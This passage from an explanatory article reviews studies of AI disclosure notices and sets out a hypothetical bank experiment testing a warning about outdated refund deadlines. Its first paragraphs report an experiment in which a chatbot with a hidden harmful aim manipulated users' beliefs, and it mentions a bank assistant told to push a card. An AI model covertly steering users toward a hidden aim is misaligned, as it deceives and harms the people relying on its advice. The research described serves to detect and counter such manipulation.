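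The largest effect came from notices about individual messages. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After the first three exchanges, about half the participants saw flags under manipulative messages. Opening a flag highlighted the wording, named the tactic and explained which hidden aim it served. Beliefs moved towards the chatbot's aim by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the flags, and by 3.3 points with them.

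It is unclear how much of that came from the detail, because the experiment had no group with a general warning and the interface interrupted the chat to make sure people saw the first notice. Every participant also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results don't show whether false alarms would make people reject honest advice. A bank that tells its assistant to push a card is unlikely to flag its own sales tactics, so someone else would probably have to provide a tool like this.

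The position of a notice matters too. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version and found that participants read tags directly below messages but rarely used a detailed panel at the side. A bank, for example, should put a warning about refund deadlines directly under the answer about refunds.

Showing sources helps only if people use them. Earlier experiments found that even random citations can raise trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more. One said they "had to check what it claimed". This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that lowering people's trust would make them check more.

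None of these experiments tested a notice stating the assistant's confidence in an answer. Such a notice can mislead people unless it matches the assistant's accuracy, because people tend to believe answers that sound certain. If a bank's staff check 200 answers marked "90% certain" and find only 150 correct, the bank should remove the label or lower the percentage.

The clearest evidence on whether notices prompt checking comes from news. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that 40 readers checked sources more often when an article carried an AI notice, whether it was one line or detailed. Only the detailed notice lowered trust. A short notice may therefore encourage checking without lowering trust, but the sample was small, and people who open a source can still miss the mistake. Smith and colleagues' test of flags comes closest to showing that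 a notice helps people resist a bad answer. It doesn't show that people challenged the chatbot more often, because the researchers analysed replies only from people who saw the flags.

### Testing a notice

Suppose the bank's assistant sometimes quotes old refund deadlines, and the bank wants to know whether a warning would help while it fixes the documents. It can compare two versions of its notice. Both begin, "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person." The second also puts this warning under each refund answer: "This assistant sometimes quotes an old deadline. Check the date in the policy linked here."

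The bank shouldn't give real customers wrong answers on purpose, so it starts with a paid panel and dummy accounts. Each person asks five refund questions and gets one wrong answer at a random point. Every answer has a link to the correct policy below it. Participants then say what the customer should do, and earn a small bonus for each correct decision. Afterwards the bank tells them which answer was wrong.

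The main outcome is the share of wrong answers that people correct. The bank should report it beside the share of right answers that they reject, because a notice that makes people doubt everything would do well on the first measure alone. The results might look like this:

| | AI notice only | AI notice and warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 20% | 35% |
| Right answers rejected | 5% | 7% |

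With about 140 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting that 15-point improvement. If one in ten of the assistant's real refund answers is wrong, the warning would help customers catch 15 more mistakes in every 1,000 answers, but would also make them reject 18 more correct ones. The warning is worthwhile if doubtful customers spend a minute reading the policy, but not if they give up valid claims. The panel is too small to confirm a two-point rise in rejections, so the bank has to watch for that after launch.

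The bank can then try both versions on real customers and count how many open the policy or contact staff. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,060 customers per group. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a similar trial in which an AI caller tells some of 8,000 customers why an AI is calling. The main outcome is whether the customer books an appointment, and no results have been posted. They planned to give all of a day's customers the same version, but the bank should assign each customer separately, because people who get in touch on a Monday may differ from those who do so on a Friday.

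The bank should also ask a sample of customers whether they dealt with a person, an AI or both, and compare the answers by age and language. It shouldn't ask how much the notice influenced them. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate a disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.12 even for texts without one. If the warning leads more people to open the policy but they don't correct more mistakes, the bank should put the current deadline at the top of the policy page.
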